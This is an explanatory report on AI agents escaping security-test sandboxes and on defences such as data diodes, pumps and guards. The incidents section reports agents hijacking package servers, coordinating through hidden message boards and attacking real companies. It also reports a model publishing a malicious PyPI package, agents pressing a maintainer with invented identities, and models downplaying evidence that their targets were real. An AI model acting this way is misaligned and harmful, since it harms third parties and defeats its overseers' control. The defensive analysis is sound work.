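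From July 27 to August 28, JFrog's page gained 43 entries, compared with 20 from December 2021 to January 2026. The increase is probably due more to closer inspection than to worse software, since many of the entries cover old versions. This suggests that an operator who counted Artifactory's known flaws in early 2026 would have badly underestimated how many it had.

The last and most serious flaw, which JFrog disclosed on August 28, could let someone with no account become an administrator in the default configuration. The attacker needed only network access to the server, which any sandbox that installs packages from it must have. Removing the shared credential, as OpenAI did in July, would not have protected against a flaw like this. Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), from Canada's cybersecurity agency, mentions reports that attackers were already exploiting the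 flaw. On September 2, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Nine days later, CISA added two more Artifactory flaws, one of them from the July 27 batch.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) concludes that speed of repair now matters most, and praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Speed does matter for the flaws that outsiders were exploiting in September. JFrog repairs its cloud service itself, but operators who host the server themselves have to install each update. In July, however, fast repair was not enough. OpenAI had a rebuilt server running within hours of opening the incident, and the agents got through it again in less than two days.

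### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests for cases in which a model might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents involving six runs. All took place in test environments from Irregular, the firm whose misconfigured exercise had also let an OpenAI model attack a real website. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company knew until the review.

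In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the system was real.

In the third incident, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in the fictional company's files that told new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. The model registered an account on the real PyPI and published a malicious package under that name. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent out that company's credentials, and the model used them to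 get further into the company's systems. A read-only route to PyPI would have let the model download the packages it needed without letting it publish one.

Anthropic first described the incidents as more an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew part of that judgment. It found that the models had played down evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

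The first review had also missed some transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The network design had the same gap under either account of the cause. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Monitoring would have been a weaker substitute. One set of monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled them too. A simple test of whether the sandbox could reach an outside address would not have depended on the model's reasoning.

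### Deliberate access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately opened the connection so that agents could download the tools they needed and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge by seven models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

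In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. The activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

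No model escaped its sandbox, as AISI stresses, but the agents didn't need to, because the route for fetching tools also gave them access to the rest of the internet. A typical allowlist would probably have blocked Tor, but much of the activity took place on GitHub, which such lists usually allow. One agent left public messages there for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. The agents were using GitHub, a public site, as a shared message board, much as agents at OpenAI had used Artifactory.

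The counts from Anthropic and AISI can't be used to compare how often models misbehave. Anthropic counted every run in which a model might have had internet access, across many kinds of test. AISI gave every agent access and set a single hard challenge, and errors in the instructions sometimes made it look impossible. AISI has since decided that testers must justify internet access each time instead of having it by default.

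### Was OpenAI's sandbox built wrongly?

In its defence, OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got out by chaining together zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker when first exploited. JFrog agrees that the flaws were zero-days and estimates that the whole chain of events took 3 million GPU hours of computing, which few security testers could match before a product goes into use. OpenAI also says that its controls balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

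Critics think the design was at fault. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told the technology news site The Stack that giving agents a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". In his design, an agent asks a person or another agent outside the sandbox for a package, and they put it in a location the agent can read but not write to. Keirstead added that high-security tests normally put such an environment behind a hardware data diode. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar also treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as containment failures whose outcome could depend on long-established security basics.

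OpenAI's report shows that it had monitoring in place, and that people saw the alerts and let the tests continue or resume. Before the report came out, Keirstead had also suspected that OpenAI had no monitoring.

The zero-day defence explains only part of the failure. Agents built the first message board with the credential OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. Reaching the internet did require unknown flaws, but they were of familiar kinds. JFrog's page already listed a critical flaw from 2024 that let users with few rights become administrators, and one from 2022 that could let them run code on the server. An engineer could reasonably have assumed that the server had more flaws, even though nobody could have predicted the particular ones of 2026. The defence is much weaker for the second failure, because agents had already taken over Artifactory once by July 7, when OpenAI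 resumed its tests.

OpenAI had considered that agents might break out, but concentrated on isolating the sandbox from its host machine. On July 1, its engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk that recommended small virtual machines over containers and warned that overzealous models might attack their own host. The Stack concluded in July that the sandbox had not been the problem. The later report complicates that conclusion, since agents broke into the machines beneath their sandboxes on July 9. But they had reached the internet the day before, so stronger isolation would not have closed the package path.

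An engineer who accepts OpenAI's account would keep a server that fetches packages on request and add protections that don't depend on that server. Each sandbox would have its own credential, and alerts would go to someone with the authority to stop a test. A separate firewall would limit the server to the registries it needs. This firewall should have blocked the external bug tracker that agents reached on July 8. It might not have blocked Hugging Face, which a package server may have good reason to contact for models and datasets. Another flaw could still open the path again, and the engineer would have to rely on noticing it quickly.

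If the critics are right, the remedy is to remove the package server's internet connection, using an offline mirror or one-way hardware. An agent that took over the server could then not use it to reach the internet. But the server would also need to be isolated from the operator's internal systems. On July 19, OpenAI's agents moved from Artifactory to the machine it ran on, became administrators of a research cluster, and used credentials they found to create new entry points from the public internet. Agents could also still use a disconnected server to leave each other messages, unless each sandbox had its own copy or the store was truly read-only.

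Keirstead's proposal works best when the operator knows in advance what a task needs. People could not answer every request from tens of thousands of agents running at once, and an agent that answered instead of people would itself be reading messages from the sandbox. The agents that started the trouble in May were also missing files that no package mirror would have held. A stricter design would leave agents missing more files, so it needs an acceptable way for them to report what is missing. OpenAI now rewards its models in training for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

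In practice, OpenAI has moved towards its critics' position. It removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes after the incident, and its new rules bar high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly, apart from a cached service for specific needs.

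## Data diodes: what one-way hardware guarantees

The package server that OpenAI's agents broke through was a program, and anyone who finds the right flaw in a program can change what it does. A data diode removes the physical means of sending data in one direction, so no software flaw on either side can restore it. Fred Cohen described such a device in 1988 as a digital diode. Curt Nilsen arrived at a similar design while working on arms control at Sandia, a US national laboratory, according to Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure*. He wanted to get the same unclassified data to people on both classified and unclassified computers.

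### The missing fibre

*An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999), a report for Australia's defence science organisation, explains how to make a data diode from ordinary parts. Fibre-optic network devices normally use two fibres, one for each direction, with a light-emitting diode at one end of each fibre and a light sensor at the other. Stevens left out one of the fibres. If the remaining fibre runs from a light on the source side to a sensor on the sandbox side, nothing carries light back. Network devices that send and receive over a single fibre through one shared component are unsuitable.

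Many fibre-optic devices will not transmit unless they detect an incoming signal, and a data diode provides no return signal. Stevens added a third device on the source side only to send light to the sender. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes using a splitter that returns part of the sender's own light to it. Story and den Besten also put electrical tape over the unused transmitter at the receiving end. Their parts cost about $70 in spring 2025.

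Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, according to Story and den Besten, although their source for that figure is from 2012. BAE Systems sells a one-way optical repeater that sits between two servers, in versions for 100 Mbit/s, 1 Gbit/s and 10 Gbit/s. Arbit (2022) also lists a 10 Gbit/s model. The higher price of commercial diodes usually includes transfer software and often a formal certification.

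Some products sold as data diodes do not physically omit the return fibre. Isode, for example, uses the term for an appliance that enforces the direction of application messages. *Protecting Networks with Intelligent Diodes* (Dahlstrom and Taylor, 2022) describes a device with a programmable chip between two network ports. The circuit board has wiring for both directions, and the chip's configuration leaves the return path unconnected. With a different configuration, the same hardware lets some return traffic through so that ordinary connections work. A third port lets an administrator monitor the device or change its settings.

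A buyer should ask what would have to change for data to flow backwards. If the diode has no return fibre, somebody would have to enter the room and connect a cable. If a programmable chip enforces the direction, a new configuration could be enough, so the guarantee also depends on who can load one.

### What the guarantee covers

A correctly installed diode guarantees that no data crosses one particular link against its permitted direction, even when malicious software is running on both sides. According to Stevens, this depends on there being no fibre from a transmitter on the receiving side to a sensor on the sending side, and on nobody having replaced the receiving sensor with a part that can also transmit. An inspector can confirm the first condition by looking, and Stevens thought the second should be easy to verify too. The equipment still needs a locked room or cabinet, because anyone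 with physical access could bypass it.

This is a strong guarantee for an agent sandbox, where an operator can't trust the software inside. But it doesn't cover the content of the permitted traffic, or any other link. In Story and den Besten's laboratory setup, for example, the two computers were joined by an ordinary Ethernet cable as well as the diode, so that the sender could control the tests, and both machines were on the campus network. That was fine for measuring lost data, but a program on the receiving computer could have sent anything back by either route.

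An agent sandbox often has similar extra links, such as a management network, a backup system or the connection to the model. Okhravi and Sheldon (2010) warn in *Data diodes in support of trustworthy cyber infrastructure* that engineers have to understand what a diode does and doesn't protect, and where it fits in the wider system.

### Firewall rules, read-only accounts and air gaps

Unlike a data diode, a firewall rule that only lets outsiders open connections into a network still lets traffic out, because replies and acknowledgements travel back through each open connection. An engineer could write a stricter rule that drops all return traffic, but software would still enforce it. Story and den Besten point out that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the firewall could rewrite its rules. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021), a paper on industrial control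 systems, describes the difference between diodes and firewalls as one between physical law and digital logic. It adds that firewalls need regular updates, while diodes seldom do.

A read-only account limits what a user may do on a server, but the user still sends requests to it. Such requests were enough for OpenAI's agents to build their second message board.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, so people have to carry data across, often on USB drives. Story and den Besten call this cumbersome and insecure. A writable drive can also carry data back when it returns to the source side for its next load. An air gap that nobody crosses protects a sandbox better than a diode does, because it blocks data in both directions. An operator who uses a diode trades protection in one direction for automatic, continuous delivery.

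### From an ordinary transfer to a one-way stream

Most software can't send a file directly through a diode. File transfers generally use TCP, an internet protocol in which the two computers exchange messages to open a connection and the receiver then keeps confirming what has arrived. A diode has no return path, so the connection can't open. Engineers therefore put a server on each side of the diode to handle the exchanges that need replies.

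One program for this is lidi, an open-source tool from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, whose developers were still updating it in March 2026. ANSSI's *Command line parameters* describes how data moves through it. For a package mirror, a transfer would go like this:

1. A download job on the source side fills a mirror from the public registries.
2. The job opens a normal TCP connection to the sending server and passes it the files. The sending server supplies all the replies that TCP expects.
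3. The sending server cuts the data into packets, adds repair data, and sends everything using UDP, a simpler protocol that needs no replies.
4. The packets cross the diode as light.
5. The receiving server puts the packets in order and rebuilds any that are missing.
6. The receiving server passes the files over a second TCP connection to a package server on the sandbox side, which serves them as an offline mirror.

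This is a protocol break, since each TCP connection ends at its own server and only the content crosses. The confirmation in step 2 therefore shows only that the files reached the sending server, so the download job can appear to succeed even if they never reach the sandbox side.

The receiving server still runs ordinary software that processes outside data, so it can have exploitable flaws. Story and den Besten counted 3,592 lines of code in lidi and 887,355 in its dependencies. Their own program, pydiode, has 1,887 lines and uses only Python's standard library. A smaller program is easier to check. An attacker who exploited a flaw to take complete control of the receiving server still could not send data back through the diode.

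### What the sender no longer learns

Without a return path, the sender gets no acknowledgements, so it can't detect that a packet was lost and resend it. According to ANSSI, it can't even detect whether a receiver exists. lidi sends a short "heartbeat" message every five seconds, and the receiver displays a warning if ten seconds pass without one, so people on the sandbox side can notice that the sender has stopped. If the receiver crashes, though, the sender keeps sending, and a week's updates could be lost unless somebody on the sandbox side is watching.

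The two servers can't exchange the messages that normally set up and control a connection. Computers on a local network usually exchange messages to find each other's hardware addresses, but here an engineer may have to enter the receiver's address by hand. The receiver can't signal the sender to slow down. Ordinary web encryption also begins with an exchange of messages, so Dahlstrom and Taylor encrypt files with a key that the operator has copied to the sender in advance.

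Forward error correction makes up for some of this. The sender adds extra data that the receiver can use to reconstruct what is missing. For example, a sender transmitting the numbers 4, 7 and 2 could also send their sum, 13. If any one of the four numbers is lost, the receiver can work it out from the other three.

lidi uses a much more flexible code called RaptorQ, which can produce as many repair packets as the sender wants. Luby, Shokrollahi and colleagues (2011), in *RaptorQ Forward Error Correction Scheme for Object Delivery*, specify the code. If the original data fills 1,000 packets, almost any 1,000 of the packets sent, original or repair, are normally enough to recover it. Occasionally the receiver needs slightly more.

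### A worked example, and why bursts spoil it

Suppose a sender divides a mirror into groups of 1,000 data blocks and adds 10 repair blocks to each group. The receiver can recover a group from any 1,000 of its 1,010 blocks. If each block independently has a 0.1% chance of being lost, each group loses about one block on average.

Without repair blocks, all 1,000 data blocks would arrive only 37% of the time, since 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37. With them, the group fails only if more than 10 blocks are lost. Writing C(1010, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* blocks out of 1,010, the chance of failure is

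P(failure) = Σ C(1010, *k*) × 0.001^*k* × 0.999^(1010 − *k*), summed from *k* = 11 to 1,010

which comes to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, or roughly one in 100 million.

However, if each block fits into a standard network packet of about 1,460 bytes, a 1 TB mirror has around 685,000 groups, so the chance of losing at least one is about 0.7%. For 10 TB it is about 7%. Doubling the number of repair blocks to 20 would cut the failure rate to about one group in 10²⁰ and would add only 1% more traffic.

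These figures assume that losses are independent, which they aren't in practice. At 1 Gbit/s, 11 full-sized packets pass in about 0.13 milliseconds. If the receiver's buffer is full and the receiving program pauses for that long, the receiver can lose 11 packets in a row. If all 11 belong to one group, 10 repair blocks aren't enough to recover the group.

Story and den Besten measured this by sending terabytes of data through their diode. On Linux, 99.99% of the lost packets were lost because the receiving program was too slow to empty its buffer. Other causes removed only about one packet in 50 million. These rare losses also came in clusters, and one trial lost 109 packets. If the losses were independent, a group would almost never lose 11 packets at that rate.

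lidi's default settings are close to the worked example, with the same number of repair packets for about half as much data. ANSSI's *Oneshot Lidi* gives a block size of 734,928 bytes with 2% repair data, which works out at 502 data packets and 10 repair packets. In 10,000 test transfers of 1 gigabit each, 71 failed. A 1 TB mirror is equivalent to 8,000 such transfers, so at this rate more than 50 of them would fail. When Story and den Besten raised the repair data to 50%, all 10,000 transfers succeeded, even though 93 of them lost packets. That is a good result for a 1 TB mirror. But the whole test moved only 1.25 TB, so it can't rule out a failure somewhere in 10 TB.

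The comparison is a little unfair to lidi because Story and den Besten tested only settings that don't require administrator rights. On Linux, this limited the receive buffer to 213 kB, which holds less than 2 milliseconds of traffic at full speed. ANSSI's *Tweaking parameters* tells operators to increase the buffer to about 97.5 MB, which could hold more than three-quarters of a second. Operators who do this should lose far fewer packets.

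Repair data also works better when other packets separate it from the data it protects. pydiode sends 100 packets, then sends the same 100 again, so it can survive the loss of up to 100 packets in a row. In the Linux tests, it had no failures at any speed when it sent everything twice.

Slowing the sender often helps when a receiver can't keep up, as Stevens recommended, but it can also make transfers fail. Story and den Besten found that one simple receiver completed 99.6% of transfers at full speed but only 33% when the sender was slowed to 500 Mbit/s. They advise developers to make the receiver faster first and then add repair data.

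Some losses will still be too large to repair. Lidi's *Session* describes a variant of lidi in which losing one block makes the receiver discard the rest of the session, so its documentation recommends short sessions. Stevens gave every file a serial number so a program on the receiving side could list the missing ones. A person then passed the list to the sending side, because an electronic connection could become a covert channel. The list is still information leaving the sandbox side, but it's short and a person can read it first. For a package mirror, an operator can avoid sending a list by resending every file a day later. Hash pins on the sandbox side will catch any file that arrives damaged.

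### How long a mirror takes to cross

At a full 1 Gbit/s, transferring 1 TB takes 8,000 seconds. Real transfers take longer because of repair data and speed limits. The table extrapolates from the fastest settings at which Story and den Besten had no failures on Linux, assuming transfer time is proportional to the amount of data.

| Method | 1 TB | 10 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Full line speed, nothing added | 2 h 13 min | 22 h 13 min |
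| lidi with 50% repair data | 3 h 35 min | 1 day 12 h |
| pydiode, everything sent twice | 5 h 13 min | 2 days 4 h |
| UDPcast, an older open-source tool | 8 h 51 min | 3 days 16 h |

All of PyPI would take about six and a half days to transfer with lidi. Only the first delivery needs to be this big, since later ones can contain just the new files. A curated mirror of a few hundred gigabytes would take an hour or two.

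A 10 Gbit/s diode could cut these times to about a tenth if the receiving server can keep up. Story and den Besten note that commercial vendors don't publish reliability figures, so buyers have little evidence for comparing products.

### Import and export

A data diode's direction determines what it protects. NCC Group's *Private sector cyber resilience and the role of data diodes* distinguishes protecting secrets from protecting assets. An import diode, which carries data from the source side to the sandbox, protects the sandbox's secrets. An export diode, which carries data from the sandbox to the source side, protects the sandbox itself from attack.

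An import diode suits package delivery because no request, credential or source code can leave through it, and the agent can't use it to attack anyone else's server. It doesn't stop hostile content from entering, however. Stevens notes that imported code could destroy data, alter it or overload the system, and that a document containing a malicious macro could do the same. Packages therefore need the same defences as any other imported file, such as virus checks or a guard. A malicious package can't send data back over the same link, so it would need another route to get a private key out of the sandbox.

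Industrial plants often use diodes to send data out. A power station can send its instrument readings to an office network without letting anyone there reach its controls. Stevens suggests a similar use for a bank, which could copy selected records from a tightly controlled system to one that managers and regulators can read. Nothing done to the copy would change the original.

An export diode on an agent sandbox would let results out and keep outsiders from getting in. It would also let out anything else the agent can read. Stevens warns that hostile code could send sensitive data through a diode installed this way without anyone's consent. That risk may be acceptable for an agent that holds no secrets and starts from an image with all its dependencies installed. The agent would get no replies through the diode, which makes attacking outsiders much harder, but the server on the source side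 would still have to handle whatever the agent sent.

### Two diodes facing opposite ways

An agent needs to receive packages and send out results, but installing one diode for each direction creates a two-way connection, even if both diodes work as promised. The sandbox can send a request through the export diode, and a program on the source side can fetch the answer and return it through the import diode. With suitable software at each end, even an ordinary TCP connection could run over the pair.

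Under the secrecy rule from military computing, the pair is therefore no better than an ordinary download, which the rule allows only between systems at the same secrecy level.

Some vendors openly sell paired diodes, one for each direction. Owl Cyber Defense's *Data Diodes and Unidirectional Gateways* lists "secure two-way communication" among the capabilities of true data diodes. Two diodes have an advantage over one ordinary cable because traffic in each direction has to pass through its own equipment, where an engineer can install separate checks. But the protection then comes from those checks, since no physical barrier stops secrets from leaving or outside attacks from entering.

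Two diodes can form a two-way path even if they are in different racks. Suppose an agent's results go through an export diode to a developer's server, where a program reads them and automatically adds packages to the next import. The agent can then influence what the source side requests from the internet, even though each link is one-way. An engineer has to trace the whole route, including the programs and people that connect one link to another.

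### The NRL Pump

Engineers have also looked for a compromise that restores acknowledgements without opening a full return path. The best-known is the Pump, from the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL). In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) explain that transfers without acknowledgements are unreliable, but transfers with them can leak. Even if every acknowledgement is identical, a program on the receiving side can pass information to the sender through a covert timing channel, by controlling when each one arrives.

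The Pump sits between the two sides and buffers up to *n* messages. When a message arrives from the source side, the Pump stores it and sends back its own acknowledgement. Separately, it delivers the message to the sandbox side and deletes it once the sandbox side confirms receipt. The sender can therefore discard its copy as soon as the Pump has the message. If the buffer keeps its contents during a power cut, the message survives a crash.

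The sandbox side usually has no direct effect on when the sender gets its acknowledgement. But when the buffer is full, the Pump has to wait for the sandbox side to accept a message before it can store another, so a program in the sandbox can control the delay.

Kang and Moskowitz reduce this leak by adding a random delay to each acknowledgement. They choose the average delay so that

average wait for the sender ≈ recent average response time of the sandbox side

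If the sender waited longer than the sandbox's average response time, transfers would be needlessly slow, and if it waited less, the buffer would fill up because messages would arrive faster than they left. A sandbox program that slows its responses to send a signal also raises the average, which slows its later signals. When nobody is trying to leak anything, the delays barely reduce speed. The random delays follow an exponential distribution, which has no maximum, because a program could send a clear signal by waiting longer than a known maximum.

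Let *O* be the fixed time needed to send one message and return its acknowledgement. Without the random delays, the leak could reach 1/*O* bits per unit of time. Kang and Moskowitz put the limit with the delays at 1/(*nO*), where *n* is the number of messages the buffer holds. If *O* is one millisecond and the buffer holds 100 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10. At that rate, stealing a gigabyte of source code would take about 25 years, so the Pump protects well against bulk theft. It protects small, valuable secrets poorly, because stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take less than half a minute.

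The limit is also less certain than the formula suggests. Kang and Moskowitz said that a full analysis of one way of exploiting the channel would be complicated, and that they "feel" the limit still holds in that case.

Stevens describes a data diode as the extreme case of a pump, in which the acknowledgement channel has no capacity, and expected a pump to be much harder to evaluate than a diode. An inspector can see that a diode has no return fibre, but a pump handles traffic in both directions, so the inspector has to trust the device. The Naval Research Laboratory built one, and *The Pump*, a history of the project by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck (2005), reports difficulties with manufacturing and certification.

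Dahlstrom and Taylor offer a newer solution called Turnstile, which is sold through the company Web Sensing. When the receiver confirms that a transfer is complete, the chip intercepts the confirmation and generates a separate response for the sender. The sender still learns that the transfer succeeded, and the receiver determines whether and when the response appears, so Dahlstrom and Taylor's claim that no information passes from the output to the input can't be strictly true. The design may well stop an attacker from sending harmful data back through the device, but it doesn't remove the timing problem that Kang and Moskowitz were trying to limit.

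Neither device would let an agent request a missing package, since both send back only confirmations. For a package mirror, their benefit is more reliable delivery, and an operator with a plain diode can get much the same reliability by sending the files twice.

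## Guards: checking and rebuilding what crosses

An import diode delivers data without checking it, so a guard has to do the checking. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), guidance from Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, uses "guard" to mean a network proxy that also filters the data it passes on, typically when data leaves a network. The same method works for imports. A cross-domain solution usually combines guards with diodes, logging and strict administration, although some vendors use "guard" and "cross-domain solution" interchangeably.

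A firewall decides which network connections to allow and relays the traffic on them, while a guard ends each connection and decides whether each item may cross. A virus scanner also inspects content, but it looks for signs of known attacks and passes everything else. A guard blocks anything that doesn't match a description of what may cross. Guards contain a lot of software, which can have flaws, so engineers sometimes put the guard between two diodes that point the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this a diode sandwich.

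### One spreadsheet, stage by stage

Suppose an agent needs a spreadsheet of weather readings that someone has downloaded on the source side. The spreadsheet has columns for date, station and temperature, plus a chart and a macro (a small program embedded in the file). The operator has configured the guard to accept data tables and deliver them as CSV, a plain text format with one row per line and commas between the values.

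1. Protocol break. One component of the guard ends the network conversation with the sender and takes out the file. Nexor's *Secure Delivery of a Payload*, an explanation by a British vendor, calls this component the catcher. A second component, the thrower, later opens a new conversation with the destination. An attacker may still break into the catcher and use it to attack the thrower, so Nexor suggests a data diode between them when information flows only one way.

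2. Identification of type. The guard works out what the file really is. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency, rules out relying on the file name alone and calls for checks against the format's specification. A program with a spreadsheet's name gets no further.

3. Structural check. A modern Excel file is a compressed archive of smaller files. The guard unpacks it and checks each part, including any files embedded in those parts. It limits the memory and disk space for this step because a small archive can expand enough to overwhelm the machine. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), the guard must block any file it can't inspect and decrypt encrypted files before checking them.

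4. Conversion. The converter reads the values in the three columns, writes them to a new CSV file, and discards the original. The macro and chart don't cross because CSV has no place for them. The converter never has to work out whether the macro was malicious.

5. Independent verification. A separate component, which never handles the original spreadsheet, compares the CSV with a schema, an exact description of what the file may contain. Here the schema might require three fields per row, a valid date, a station from a fixed list, and a temperature between −90 and 60 °C. The schema also has to suit the program that will open the file. Some spreadsheet programs treat certain text as a formula, for instance, so text fields need a restricted set of characters.

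6. Release. If every check succeeds, the thrower sends the CSV to the sandbox side. The guard holds suspicious files for review. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), from New Zealand's government security manual, requires the reviewer to be a trusted source other than the file's originator. A filter that crashes must also stop the transfer, since nobody knows what it would have found.

7. Log. The guard records what each filter did and what it decided. GCSB requires agencies with classified systems to audit their complete import logs at least monthly. The guard also resets the converter to a clean state, so a spreadsheet that managed to take it over can't affect the next file.

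Official guidance differs on how much a guard should reveal about a rejected file. The Australian Signals Directorate says failed transfers should give users no security-related feedback. The UK's older principles, as reproduced in the vendor brochure *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (Everfox, 2024), call for feedback on processing. For imports, an operator can largely satisfy both by reporting rejections only on the sandbox side, which tells the agent that its dataset isn't coming without informing an attacker on the source side.

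### Separate converters and verifiers

The converter is the most exposed part of a guard because reading a complicated format takes a lot of code, and whoever made the file controls what that code reads. A malicious spreadsheet could exploit a flaw to take over the converter and output anything the attacker chose. If the converter also approved files for release, the whole guard would fail.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed this in its pattern for safely importing data. Glasswall's vendor presentation, *Secure UK government networks & systems*, summarises the pattern as turning complex formats into simple ones and then verifying the syntax and meaning of the result. The verifier can be much smaller than the converter because a simple format with a fixed schema takes little code to check. An attacker who controls the converter can still falsify the temperatures, but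 can't get a macro past a verifier that accepts only dates, station names and numbers.

Everfox divides the work among three physical devices. A server on the source side extracts the content into a simple structure, a programmable chip checks that structure, and a server on the sandbox side builds a new file from it. Everfox says its extraction and building software can stop zero-day attacks because it deliberately doesn't try to detect malicious content. This approach is sound against attacks that depend on a malformed file, but it doesn't stop false or harmful content in a correctly formed one.

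As with a programmable data diode, the chip's guarantee depends on who can change its configuration. In the first version of Everfox's verifier, changing the logic required physical access. The second version has a cryptographically protected management interface, so its guarantee also depends on that interface.

The NCSC is now replacing its import pattern. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that new patterns will gradually replace the old ones, and that the new guidance describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves. The guidance, *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate risk. It is meant for organisations facing attackers who can find zero-days and chain attacks together, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

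### The redundancy rule

Designers assume that any single filter will eventually fail. Their rule for coping with this is often called RAIN, for redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable. The acronym also appears in Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions*.

Redundancy means having more than one filter for each type of data. It helps only if the filters are independent, because two copies of one program have the same flaws. NIST defines independent filters as having different code bases, different supporting libraries and separate processes. Its example is two JPEG filters built on different vendors' libraries.

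Suppose each of two filters misses one malicious file in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same file about once in 10,000. If half of each filter's misses come from a flaw in a library they share, both miss about one file in 200, which is only half the miss rate of a single filter. Even the one-in-10,000 figure is optimistic against a capable attacker, who can look for a file that gets past both.

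"Always invoked" and "non-bypassable" mean that every item goes through every required filter and has no other way across. NIST recommends putting the filters in a single line, because parallel routes for one type of data make it possible to skip a check. A coordinating program confirms that each filter ran in the right order and finished without an error. The components that carry items between filter lines do no filtering, which keeps them simple enough to check.

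Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* describes breaking complex files, such as PDFs, into simpler elements, repeatedly if necessary, until standard filters can inspect each one.

If the sandbox's allowlist still includes the public registry, an agent can bypass a guard that follows this rule as easily as it can bypass a curated mirror. The rule also conflicts with another Australian Signals Directorate recommendation, to keep the design as simple as possible. Each added filter is more software that reads hostile data, so it needs its own isolated process.

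### What a guard can rebuild

| Dependency | Restricted form | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | CSV with a fixed schema | Formulas, macros, formatting |
| Image | New image made from the pixels | Metadata, sometimes exact pixel values |
| PDF documentation | Plain text | Layout and figures |
| Model weights in pickle format | safetensors | Any custom objects stored with the weights |
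| Source package | None that still works | |
| Compiled program | None that still works | |
| Container image | None that still works | |

Some formats need no conversion. GCSB notes that XML, a structured text format, wouldn't benefit from it, so a guard validates XML against a schema instead. Where conversion isn't suitable, GCSB recommends sanitisation, which removes the active parts of a file and leaves the rest alone. GCSB considers sanitisation less secure than conversion.

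Rebuilding a file also changes its hash, so the rebuilt file won't match a hash pin recorded on the source side. The guard has to check the original against the pin before converting it, then issue a new hash for the rebuilt version. Rebuilding can affect the agent's task too. For example, an image-recognition model tested on re-encoded images may score slightly differently from published results.

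A more serious limit for agents is that conversion preserves meaning. The Australian Signals Directorate wants conversion to change a file's underlying bytes but keep its business information. This works well against files that exploit a flaw in the program that opens them. But a sentence telling the agent to ignore its user is part of the document's meaning, so it survives even conversion to plain text. Human review helps little at scale. The Directorate warns that people cannot reliably spot hidden content without technical help, and nobody can read a 44 TB text dataset.

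### Pickle and safetensors

To share a trained model, developers serialise it, which means converting it to a form they can store in a file. Pickle is Python's general format for this. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, which the computer follows when it loads the file. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file that would delete everything on the developer's machine. Python's documentation warns against loading untrusted pickle data for this reason, as *Beyond F1* (2026) notes.

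The safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of them. Its header lists each tensor, or array of numbers, with its name, number type, shape and position in the file. A guard can check much of this with arithmetic. For example, a tensor with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of 16-bit numbers must take up exactly

4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes

The positions in the header must match that figure, and the tensors must not overlap. The library that loads safetensors files could still contain an ordinary flaw. The security company Trail of Bits assessed it in 2023, in a report that *PickleBall* (2025) cites.

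Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. One of those files, published by OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. An operator who refused all pickle files would lose at most about one in ten of these repositories, though possibly more among older models.

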